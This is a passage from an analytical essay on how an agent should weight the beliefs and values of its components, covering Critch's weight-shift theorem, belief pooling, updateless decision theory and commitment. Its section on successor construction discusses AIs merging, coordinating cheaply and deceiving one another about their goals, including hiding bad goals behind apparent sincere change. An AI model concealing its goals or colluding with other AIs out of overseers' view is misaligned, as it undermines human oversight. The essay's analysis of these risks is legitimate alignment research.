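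The shared model must also give each event a single probability, because people who share only a range of probabilities can still reach a spurious agreement, as the politicians described by Kurata and Nakamura do.

### Aumann's theorem

Separate components might reach a shared model just by comparing their probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule must assign the same probability to an event if their updated probabilities for it are *common knowledge*. Probabilities are common knowledge when both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

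To see why, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. We can group all the states compatible with their common knowledge by what Alice would have observed in each. Her probability of red is 0.9 in every group, so the prior probability of red across all these states, which is an average over the groups, is also 0.9. Grouping the same states by Bob's observations gives 0.1, so Alice and Bob cannot have the same prior.

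A similar argument rules out the cake bet even if Alice and Bob don't know each other's exact probabilities. If it were common knowledge that both preferred the bet to sharing, each would expect more than 20 from it in every group. The shared prior would then give the bet an expected total of more than 40, but the bet yields 30 whatever the colour.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice's and Bob's differing beliefs are common knowledge, so if both are Bayesians, Aumann's theorem implies that they didn't start from the same prior. Critch and Russell use "priors" to mean beliefs when the robot is created, while Aumann's prior comes before any evidence. They add that their own theorem requires only a "persistent disagreement" that the agent can't mediate. This condition is hard for the components of one agent to meet, because the agent can often settle an internal disagreement by passing evidence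 from one component to another.

### Why components might go on disagreeing

Aumann's theorem doesn't show that everyone should have the same prior. Components with different priors can have all the same evidence and still disagree. An agent might have such components if it learned different goals and different habits of prediction in different settings.

Components may also disagree because evidence doesn't reach all of them. Someone may notice signs of trouble at a firm while worrying about money, then fail to recall them when planning a long holiday. As in the urn example, the agent should pool the evidence. If the agent instead gave the interest in income more weight because more evidence had reached it, the agent would still plan its free time without considering the signs of trouble.

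The hardest cases are values that include beliefs about the world. A man's fear of flying combines a wish to stay alive with a belief that planes are dangerous. Suppose this fear assigns each flight a 5 per cent chance of crashing, while his love of travel assigns almost none. If the two start with equal weights and he watches 50 planes land safely, the weight-shift rule reduces the fear's weight to about 7 per cent. That is reasonable if the weight measures how far he should trust the fear's forecasts. But in the theorem, the same weight also determines how much his wish to stay alive counts. He would give that wish less weight when deciding whether to drive on an icy road, although he has learned nothing about roads or the value of his life.

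### Separate weights for beliefs and values

The main alternative gives each component two weights, one for its beliefs and one for its values, and lets evidence move only the first. The agent combines the beliefs by *linear pooling*, which takes a weighted average of the components' probabilities:

$$P(s) = \sum_i b_i\,P_i(s).$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief weight of component $i$, and the belief weights sum to 1. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* uses the example of Raquel, who moves her probability for a claim part of the way towards Quassim's. If her probability is 0.2, his is 0.8 and she gives his opinion a weight of 0.25, her new probability is 0.35. The weight expresses something like her trust in Quassim and does not measure how much his welfare matters to her.

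When the agent observes $o$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,P_i(o)\,P_i(s \mid o)}{\sum_j b_j\,P_j(o)}.$$

This is again a weighted average of the components' updated probabilities. The belief weights change by the same formula as the weights in Critch's theorem, but the agent uses them differently. With $w_i$ for the fixed value weights and $h$ for the history so far, the two rules choose the action $a$ that maximises:

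$$\text{Weight shift:}\quad \sum_i w_i(h)\,E_i[u_i \mid h,a]$$

$$\text{Separate weights:}\quad \sum_i w_i \sum_j b_j(h)\,E_j[u_i \mid h,a]$$

Under the first rule, the agent uses Alice's beliefs to estimate what is good for Alice and Bob's beliefs to estimate what is good for Bob. Under the second, it averages over both world-models to estimate what is good for each of them.

Suppose all the weights start at 0.5 and the robot sees a red cake. Alice's world-model now has a weight of 0.9, while her values keep their weight of 0.5. Giving her the whole cake scores $0.5 \times 30 = 15$, and so does giving it to Bob. Sharing scores 20, so the robot cuts the cake in half.

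The robot has still learned something useful. If Alice and Bob treat the colours of successive cakes as independent, the pooled probability that the next cake will be red rises from 0.5 to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Suppose the next cake will be worthless without a sauce that matches its colour, and the robot must order the sauce in advance. It will order the sauce for red cakes and plan to share the cake. If Alice's model is right, Bob benefits as much as she does.

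The robot then can't carry out a bet that both Alice and Bob wanted. Each expected 27 from the bet and gets 20 without it. An agent that keeps its value weights fixed must give up ex ante Pareto when its components disagree. How much this matters depends on whose estimate one uses. The pooled probabilities made red and green equally likely at the start, so by that estimate the bet was worth only 15 to each of them. Two people who reject the pooled estimate can reasonably complain that the robot has overruled them. Within one agent, though, the 27 may come from a world-model that the agent has good reason to trust only partly.

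The agent can keep a weaker unanimity principle. In *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence*, Pivato proposes respecting only shared preferences that remain stable in the long run as people update on new information. He shows that a planner who follows this principle must still be a utilitarian. Alice and Bob's agreement to bet on the cake doesn't qualify, because it ends as soon as they see the colour.

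Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, argue that forming a collective belief is an epistemic problem and weighting people's utilities is an ethical one, so no single theorem should be expected to solve both. They derive the weighted sum of utilities, without constraining the collective belief, from choices in which people with different beliefs nearly agree on the probabilities. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature may still all give its fifth decimal place about a one in ten chance of being a seven. A separate theorem uses choices between prospects with two possible outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. It shows that if everyone maximises expected utility, the collective belief is a weighted average of individual beliefs, but it doesn't constrain the weights given to people's utilities.

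### Why belief weights have to move

An agent can lose money if it also keeps the belief weights fixed, averaging its components' current opinions whenever it has to decide. Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show this in *Groupthink* with the example of Acme Corp, whose board is evenly divided about two factories. One bloc gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other bloc reverses these figures. Both blocs treat the two results as independent, and everyone on the board wants only to maximise expected profit.

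A stockbroker offers Acme a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Both blocs put the chance of this at 5/9, so Acme accepts. A year later the anvil factory fails. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays $37,000 if the balloon factory fails too. Neither bloc has changed its estimate for the balloon factory, so the average chance of failure is still a half, and Acme accepts again. It has paid $38,000 and will get back $37,000 whatever happens to the balloon factory. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered a matching bet with the same result.

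Acme can avoid the loss by averaging once, at the start, and then updating the average by Bayes' rule. The bloc that was pessimistic about anvils gave a 2/3 probability to the anvils failing, and the other bloc gave it 1/3, so the weights on the two blocs' beliefs become 2/3 and 1/3. The pooled chance that the balloon factory will fail is now $\tfrac23 \times \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac49$. The second bet is worth about $16,400, and Acme turns it down.

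Averaging afresh would have been harmless if both blocs had given the new evidence the same probability, because the weights would then have stayed the same. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) gives conditions of this kind, under which people learn only about a "common ground" of propositions they already agreed on.

The stockbroker's trick is a strong argument for letting evidence change the weights on beliefs. It gives no reason to change the weights on values, because everyone on the board has the same values. Dietrich's work suggests a reason to keep those weights fixed. He looks for rules that make a group maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule when its members all learn something. He also requires the group's preferences to vary continuously with its members' preferences and to respect unanimous indifference when everyone has the same beliefs about everything. Under such a rule,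 the weights on values can depend on what the members value but not on what they believe. Bayes' rule changes a group's probabilities but not its utility function, so new evidence can't change how the group trades off its members' utilities.

Critch's robot also counts as a Bayesian, but its utility function includes a fictional hidden coin. Dietrich's theorem assumes that the group's utility depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't refute the weight-shift rule. It does show that an agent needs something like the hidden coin to follow that rule and still update as a single Bayesian.

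### Geometric pooling

Dietrich's theorem requires a different way of combining beliefs. In *geometric pooling*, the agent raises each component's probability for a state to the power of the component's weight and multiplies the results:

$$P(s) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(s)^{b_i}}{\sum_t \prod_i P_i(t)^{b_i}}.$$

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains that linear pooling usually doesn't require dividing the pooled probabilities by their total, but geometric pooling does, because weighted geometric averages of probabilities needn't sum to 1. When the agent learns that some states are ruled out, Bayes' rule multiplies each component's probabilities for the remaining states by a constant, and the division cancels these constants. With geometric pooling, the agent therefore gets the same answer whether it pools before or after learning, even with fixed weights.

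Dietrich illustrates this with a version of the duel. Either the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The first man gives these states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that neither has a better weapon. If they update their beliefs and then average them with equal weights, the probability that the first man is stronger is 0.72. If they average first and then update by Bayes' rule, it is 0.83. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 in either order.

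Fixed weights have a drawback when some components predict better than others. If Alice always expects 90 per cent of cakes to be red and Bob always expects 10 per cent, the geometric pool with equal weights gives the next cake a 50 per cent chance of being red, even after ten red cakes in a row. By then the linear pool has moved almost all the way to Alice's 90 per cent. But if half the cakes are red, the geometric pool does better, because it stays at the correct figure while the linear pool swings between Alice's forecast and Bob's. So the better method depends partly on whether the components' mistakes tend to cancel out.

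The geometric result also depends on how finely the agent divides the states. Suppose the agent distinguishes dark red cakes from light red ones. Alice splits her 90 per cent evenly between them, while Bob gives 9 per cent to dark red and 1 per cent to light red. Neither has changed the total for red, but the pooled chance of red falls from 50 to about 47 per cent. Russell and colleagues prove that if a rule uses only the components' current probabilities, agrees with Bayes' rule and has no dictator, the pooled probability of a claim must sometimes depend on the probabilities the components assign to other claims. The proof does not apply to linear pooling with moving weights, which also uses the components' past predictions.

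Dietrich replies that people's probabilities often change when they consider finer possibilities, so linear pooling isn't stable in practice either. An agent can keep its value weights fixed whichever method it uses for its beliefs, and the robot will still share the cake.

### Components as hypotheses about value

Evidence should change the weights on values under one reading, in which the agent isn't sure what is valuable and treats each component value as a hypothesis about it. A value's weight is then the probability that the value is correct, so Bayes' rule applies to it. Critch considered a similar reading, in which his hidden coin stands for a real fact.

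Bayes' rule changes the probability of a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the observation more or less likely than its rivals do. Alice's values don't make a red cake more likely. In the theorem, her values gain weight after a red cake because the agent ties them to her world-model by considering only two possibilities, that Alice is right about everything or that Bob is. An agent could also consider the possibility that one of them is right about cakes and the other about what matters. The table compares an agent that treats these two questions as independent with one that ties them together.

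| Correct world-model | Correct values | Independent, before | Independent, after red | Tied, before | Tied, after red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | Alice's | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Alice's | Bob's | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's | Alice's | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's | Bob's | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Adding up the rows for the first agent gives Alice's world-model a probability of 0.9 and her values a probability of 0.5, the separate weights from the cake example. The second agent gives 0.9 to both, as in Critch's theorem. In an intermediate case, the agent starts with 0.4 on each of the two rows in which one person is right about everything, and 0.1 on each of the others. A red cake then raises the probability of Alice's values to 0.74, which is enough for the robot to give her the whole cake.

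So the agent needs a reason to think that being right about the facts is evidence of being right about value, and sometimes it has one. If a person values a ritual only because they believe that a god commands it, evidence that no such god exists should reduce the weight of that value. Or someone may think it equally likely that income or free time would do more to make their life go well, and take a month off to find out. Suppose they expect to be bored with 80 per cent probability if income matters more, and with 20 per cent probability if free time does. A boring month should then raise their probability that income matters more from 50 to 80 per cent. One could also say that this person has valued a good life all along and has learned a fact about how to get one, and this description leads to the same choices.

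A defender of the weight-shift rule might argue that good predictions are evidence of good judgement in general. If the same careful thinking produced a component's forecasts and its values, accurate forecasts would be some reason to trust the values. But the connection could easily be weak, since ambition may make someone excellent at predicting which firms will grow without making them good at judging how much growth is worth. The agent would need to know how the component acquired its values, which a record of predicting cake colours wouldn't show.

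### What the agent's architecture decides

Whether an agent needs any of these rules depends on how it stores and uses its beliefs. If all its values rely on one world-model, as a wish for scenery and a wish for speed can both rely on the same map, they don't disagree about the facts and their weights should stay fixed. If the agent has several world-models, it matters whether they can share evidence, because some apparent disagreements will disappear once they do.

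The rule with separate weights requires the agent to judge each value by every world-model, because it includes the terms $E_j[u_i]$, which use one component's beliefs to predict how well another component's values will do. This may not be possible, because Critch and Russell allow each component to have its own set of possible states and a utility function defined only on those states. A component that values pleasing a god may then have no definite utility in a world-model without a god, and the agent would have to decide how to extend the utility function before it could use separate weights. The weight-shift rule avoids this problem because it requires the agent to judge each value only by the world-model that comes with it. This is the strongest reason to think the rule suits an agent whose values and beliefs really are inseparable.

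One can partly test for such a link by showing the agent something that one component predicted and that has no bearing on value, then checking whether the agent trades off its values differently. If it does, its values are gaining influence from predictive success. The test can't show whether the components hold separate beliefs, since state-dependent utilities could produce the same choices. Settling that question would require looking inside the agent to see whether it stores its forecasts separately from its values and can correct one without changing the other.

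## Does an earlier agreement bind once the evidence is in?

Suppose an agent lets its weights change with the evidence. After a red cake, the robot's policy gives everything to Alice, and Bob would gain 20 by getting it to share instead. Bob agreed to the policy only because he expected a green cake. Now that he has seen a red one, he and Alice no longer disagree about any fact that matters to the choice.

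Critch and Russell think contracts that settle such bets could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties are still willing to uphold the contracts once the bets are settled. They expect that parties will usually keep some active control over the machine, but they don't model that case.

### Who wants to reopen the agreement

The robot itself has no reason to depart from the plan. After a red cake, its shifted weights favour serving Alice, so it still ranks the planned action highest. This holds after every possible history, as long as the robot keeps using the shifted weights.

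Alice and Bob wouldn't change the policy by mutual consent either. At each stage, the rest of the policy maximises a weighted sum of their current expected utilities. If both weights are positive, no change can help one of them without hurting the other. For example, once the cake turns out to be red, giving Bob any of it means giving Alice less.

The agreement is therefore in danger only if one party can reopen it alone. Suppose the loser can demand an equal split and succeeds with probability $q$. Alice thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of winning the bet, in which case she gets 30, or 20 if Bob's challenge succeeds. If she loses, she gets 20 if her own challenge succeeds and nothing otherwise. Her expected utility is

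$$0.9\,(30-10q) + 0.1 \times 20q = 27-7q,$$

and Bob's is the same. If challenges always succeed, the bet is worth no more than sharing. If they succeed half the time and each dispute costs both parties 4, the bet is worth 19.5, and Alice and Bob would have done better never to make it.

If Bob can ruin the cake, he can threaten to do so unless he gets half, even without a formal right to challenge. Alice would rather have 20 than nothing. Countries face a similar problem. Suppose country A has a 90 per cent chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A control with the same probability. But if A can still go to war after losing the roll, B's chance of being conquered rises to 99 per cent.

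Someone who loses a bet may still keep the agreement if there are more bets to come. Suppose there will be several cakes, the robot divides each one as soon as it sees the colour, and Bob keeps believing that 90 per cent of cakes are green. After a red first cake, he expects nothing from that cake, 18 from the second and 24.3 from the third, because he thinks green cakes will soon restore his weight. Over five cakes, he expects about 97 from keeping the agreement and 100 from equal sharing. Over six, he expects about 126 from keeping it and 120 from equal sharing, so he would accept the first loss.

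If Bob instead concluded from the first cake that all the others would be red, he would expect nothing from the agreement and would want to leave at once. So the loser who learns most from the evidence may be the hardest to keep in the agreement.

### An agent that goes back to its old weights

A single agent may have no Bob to demand a new split, but the agent itself can return to its original weights. Before seeing the cake, it gives the bet a score of 27 and sharing a score of 20, using equal weights. If it applies those weights again after seeing red, the bet scores 15 and sharing still scores 20.

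Someone could exploit this change. An agent that had planned to share the cake would give up as much as 7 points to switch to the bet, then as much as 5 to switch back once it saw the colour. It would end up sharing the cake, which it could have done without giving up any points. If the agent foresaw the second switch, it would refuse the first and share, which avoids both losses but forgoes the bet.

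Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if it carries out its plans and ignores how it got to each choice. Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of *resolute choice*, which Gustafsson criticises, still requires the agent to carry out its plans but lets it consider how it got to each choice.

The robot with shifted weights doesn't need to be resolute, since it never acts against its current ranking. An agent that still ranks outcomes by the original weights does need to be resolute, because if the cake turns out to be red, it has to give Alice everything even though it prefers to share. This agent also faces Gustafsson's question of which moment counts as the start.

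### Choosing as if before the evidence

Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) makes keeping to an earlier plan a general rule. An updateless agent finds the policy that is best by its starting probabilities and follows it whatever it observes. If Bob reasoned this way, he would let Alice have the red cake because the same policy would have given him a green one.

An updateless agent can satisfy the independence axiom when it ranks whole policies, even if its separate actions seem to violate it. So updateless decision theory (UDT) is not in itself a reason to reject independence, though some recent critics of expected utility theory cite it as one. Critch's theorem requires only this kind of updatelessness. The couple in Garrabrant's example, however, who choose Atlanta after the job in California falls through, violate independence even in their ranking of whole plans.

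*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for expected-utility maximisers that use versions of UDT. This is relevant to an agent that expects to go back to its old weights, since it has a reason to change itself now so that it can't.

It is harder to explain why someone should care about a possibility that the evidence has ruled out. In a standard test case, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you a much larger sum, but only if Omega predicted that you would pay after tails. An updateless agent pays after seeing tails, because paying was the best policy before the toss.

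*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case where Omega comes back every week and bases its request on the same coin toss. The updateless agent never stops paying, and after a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a "heads" world that never existed. The essay then replaces the coin with a digit of a fixed mathematical constant, so the alternative was never logically possible. The agent still pays if it was unsure of the digit at the start.

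The essay supports a more "open-minded" form of UDT, which a later essay by the same author links to uncertainty about which starting probabilities are correct. *Coherent Care*, written with unconvinced friends in mind, also defends UDT but doesn't present it as a perfect theory.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps UDT's recommendations but justifies them by something like "cooperating with your past self", which the post treats as separate from decision theory. This reason fits Alice and Bob well, because Bob made Alice a promise and she can hold him to it. It fits one person's values less well, because a woman who promises herself that she will follow a plan can also release herself from the promise.

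The ability to commit also creates a problem before any agreement exists. Suppose Alice and Bob will get only 5 each if they fail to agree. If Alice first commits to rejecting any policy that gives her less than 29, Bob's best reply is to accept 18. Bob can do the same to Alice, and if both commit, both get 5. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes this pattern in the game of Chicken, where a player who expects the other to yield wants to become someone who never yields. Under UDT, Alice and Bob should each follow the best policy, but which policy is best depends on what the other has already committed to.

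### Lying about what one wants

A binding agreement also gives the parties a reason to misreport their utilities. Suppose Bob says that getting no cake would make him so angry that its utility is −80, when it is really 0. After a red cake, giving everything to Alice now scores $0.9 \times 30 - 0.1 \times 80 = 19$, so the robot shares. After a green cake, it still gives everything to Bob. The last two columns use Alice's and Bob's true utilities.

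| Who exaggerates | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| Only Bob | Share | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Both | Share | Share | 20 | 20 |

Each party does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both exaggerate than if neither does. Ngo's point that a party might change itself to make an exaggerated claim true is especially troubling here. If Bob really did become that angry without cake, he would lose nothing as long as the agreement held, because he would always get at least half.

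### Building a successor together

One way to stop the losing party from backing out is to ensure that it no longer exists separately. Tim Freeman proposed a procedure for AIs called *secure joint construction*, in which one AI agrees to let a new one replace it. Both sides monitor the new AI's construction, so both know what program it runs. The old AI then shuts down and hands over all its resources.

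Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this kind of merger with trade between companies. Trading companies have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people running the company serve its owners. Dai suggests that AIs may find merging much more attractive than companies do. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he thinks AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans, for instance by combining their utility functions.

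Even so, the merged agent may not look rational by the usual standard. Dai (2008) argues in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two agents that satisfy standard decision theory may be unwilling to merge into a third agent that also satisfies it, but willing to merge into one that doesn't.

Ngo's objection that joint construction needs explicitly written goals is serious for AIs built from neural networks. If nobody can interpret the network, watching someone build a copy doesn't reveal what the copy will pursue.

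The commenter who had proposed joint construction suggested basing the merger on each AI's original goals, inferred from records of its training and past behaviour, to stop parties from changing their goals to get a better deal. A very capable AI might guess these original goals well enough to make lying pointless. Ngo doubted this, since an equally capable AI could put as much effort into deceiving as the other put into detecting deception. An AI's behaviour when it was less capable wouldn't settle the matter, because a sincere change of goals can look the same as a growing ability to hide bad ones.

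Another commenter thought AIs might learn to reveal their internal workings to each other on condition that both did so. The commenter compared this to the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly leaving some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a missile warning, a spy could report that no attack was under way. AIs with this ability could choose not to deceive each other, even if they were skilled at deception. But nobody in the exchange explained how to build the ability into a system whose goals aren't written down.

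Easy merging could also reward agents for having simple goals. Ngo noted that companies merge more easily because they have a fairly clear aim, shareholder value, and that royal marriages could unite countries because a ruler's interests stood in for the country's. One commenter worried that humans and AIs might adopt explicit utility functions to join a winning coalition before they understood what those functions should contain. Ngo agreed this was a real problem but thought agents who didn't want simpler goals would have a strong reason to coordinate against the pressure.

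Ngo proposed that the parties bargain over decision procedures instead of outcomes. For example, sub-agents might bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it produces. Ngo argued that a rational sub-agent would never bid more than the reward it expected. A commenter objected that it might overbid to mislead the others and gain more later. Such an auction makes enforcement easier, because a sub-agent that pays in advance can't refuse to pay after losing its bet. But it can't bet more than it already has, so large bets on the future would be harder to arrange.

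### How much the loser can lose

If no one can reopen the agreement, a component that predicts badly may have almost no influence for a long time. After three red cakes, Alice's weight is 729 times Bob's. The robot would then take 30 units of utility from Bob, a whole cake's worth, to give Alice as little as 0.05 units.

Bob agreed to this in advance, but he thought the probability of three red cakes in a row was only 0.001. He therefore estimated that losing a whole cake in that case reduced his expected utility by 0.03. Alice put the probability at about 0.73, which makes his expected loss nearly 22. The worse Bob's forecasts are, the more he may underestimate what he is agreeing to give up.

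The agent could limit the loss with a *minimum weight*. With two components, it calculates the shifted weights as before, then raises any weight below the minimum to the minimum and lowers the other so that they still sum to 1. If the minimum is 0.4, the weights after a red cake are 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $0.6 \times 30 = 18$, giving it to Bob scores 12, and sharing scores 20, so the robot shares. It does the same after a green cake. Alice and Bob each get 20, but each had expected 27 from the bet, so by their own estimates the safeguard leaves each of them 7 worse off.

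Any minimum above 1/3 has this effect, because the robot gives Alice the whole cake only when her weight is above 2/3. Lower minimums do not change the bet, but they still prevent the robot from sacrificing Bob for tiny gains.

| Minimum weight | Each expects from one cake | Most Bob can lose per unit gained by Alice, after three red cakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 729 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 9 |
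| 0.2 | 27 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 1.5 |

If the main worry is that a component could suffer a huge loss for a trivial gain elsewhere, a minimum of 0.1 addresses much of that worry without giving anything up in this example. A minimum of 0.4 makes sense only if the objection is to the bet itself.

The agent could also reset the weights to equal after dividing each cake. Bob would still lose the first cake, but he would start the next one level with Alice. Each expects 27 from every cake under this rule. If the weights carry over, each expects 27.9 from the second cake, about 29.2 from the third, and never more than 30 from any later one. Resetting therefore lowers what each expects by less than 3 per cake, whereas the minimum of 0.4 lowers it by at least 7.

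### A guaranteed minimum of expected utility

*Geometric UDT* guarantees each component a minimum expected utility instead of a minimum weight. In its main example, an AI gives equal probability to humans valuing puppies and to humans valuing rainbows, and will soon learn which is true. Making puppies in one possible world is worth 90 if humans value puppies, and making rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows.

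If the value under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, the best policy is to learn what humans value and make that, for an expected value of 95. Now suppose the value also depends, with equal weight, on what the AI would have done in the other possible world. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, for an expected value of 100. The learning policy still has an expected value of 95, so an updateless agent makes rainbows even after discovering that humans value puppies.

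*Geometric UDT* treats the two hypotheses as parties to a Nash bargain. If they can't agree, the AI does what an agent that updated on the evidence would do, so the bargain must give each hypothesis at least as much in expectation as that policy would. Here that policy would yield 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows, and no other policy is better for both. The AI therefore has no reason to abandon puppies altogether.

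A commenter objected that if both hypotheses give equal weight to both worlds, there is no point in finding out which world is actual, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. The author replied that this would be right if the even odds described what humans want, but that if humans have definite values they are unsure about, a policy that might ignore those values completely is bad. The author acknowledged that the method breaks down when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so the product of the gains is never above zero.

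This kind of guarantee wouldn't help Bob if the cake turned out to be red. Suppose Alice and Bob will share the cake if they fail to agree, so each is guaranteed an expected 20. The bet gives each of them an expected 27 and also maximises the product of their gains over 20. It therefore meets Bob's guarantee before the robot sees the cake, but leaves him with nothing if the cake is red. To protect him after the evidence arrives, the agent needs a limit that applies then, such as the minimum weight.

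### When a minimum weight is worth its price

The loss of 7 assumes that each component's forecast is right. Suppose an agent thinks that either Alice's or Bob's forecast is correct, and gives probability $t$ to Alice's. The bet is then worth $27t + 3(1-t)$ to Alice, which is more than 20 only if $t$ is above about 0.71. Bob's forecast would also need a probability above 0.71 for the bet to be better than sharing for him. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the bet can't be better for both. By the agent's own estimate, the minimum of 0.4 therefore always benefits at least one component, and it raises their total utility from 30 to 40 whatever the colour.

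Two people who own the cake have no such shared estimate, and a minimum weight would stop them from making a bet they both want. Neither would ask for it in advance. Bob would want it only after a red cake, when Alice would want it removed, so an outsider would probably have to impose it. That is hard to justify if they understand the bet, can bear the loss and can rely on the robot to carry it out. A minimum is easier to justify if the agreement is likely to break down anyway. When half of all challenges succeeded and each dispute lowered both parties' payoffs by 4, the bet was worth only 19.5, so both would have preferred a minimum weight of 0.4 even by their own estimates.

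An agreement's chance of surviving a challenge depends partly on facts one can check, such as who is able to challenge it, what they would have to give up to do so, and whether future bets give the loser enough reason to stay. Whether the loser *ought* to accept the result depends on whether anyone is entitled to it. Alice is entitled to it because Bob promised her the red cake and would have taken the green one himself.

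A woman who gave her ambition more weight because the forecast of the job market associated with it was accurate has no obligation to her ambition to keep doing so. She may still have good reasons to keep to the plan, since she may have turned down other work for it or may need to be able to trust her own plans in future. If no such reason applies, the plan's having once been acceptable by the standards of each of her values is a weak reason to keep neglecting one of them.
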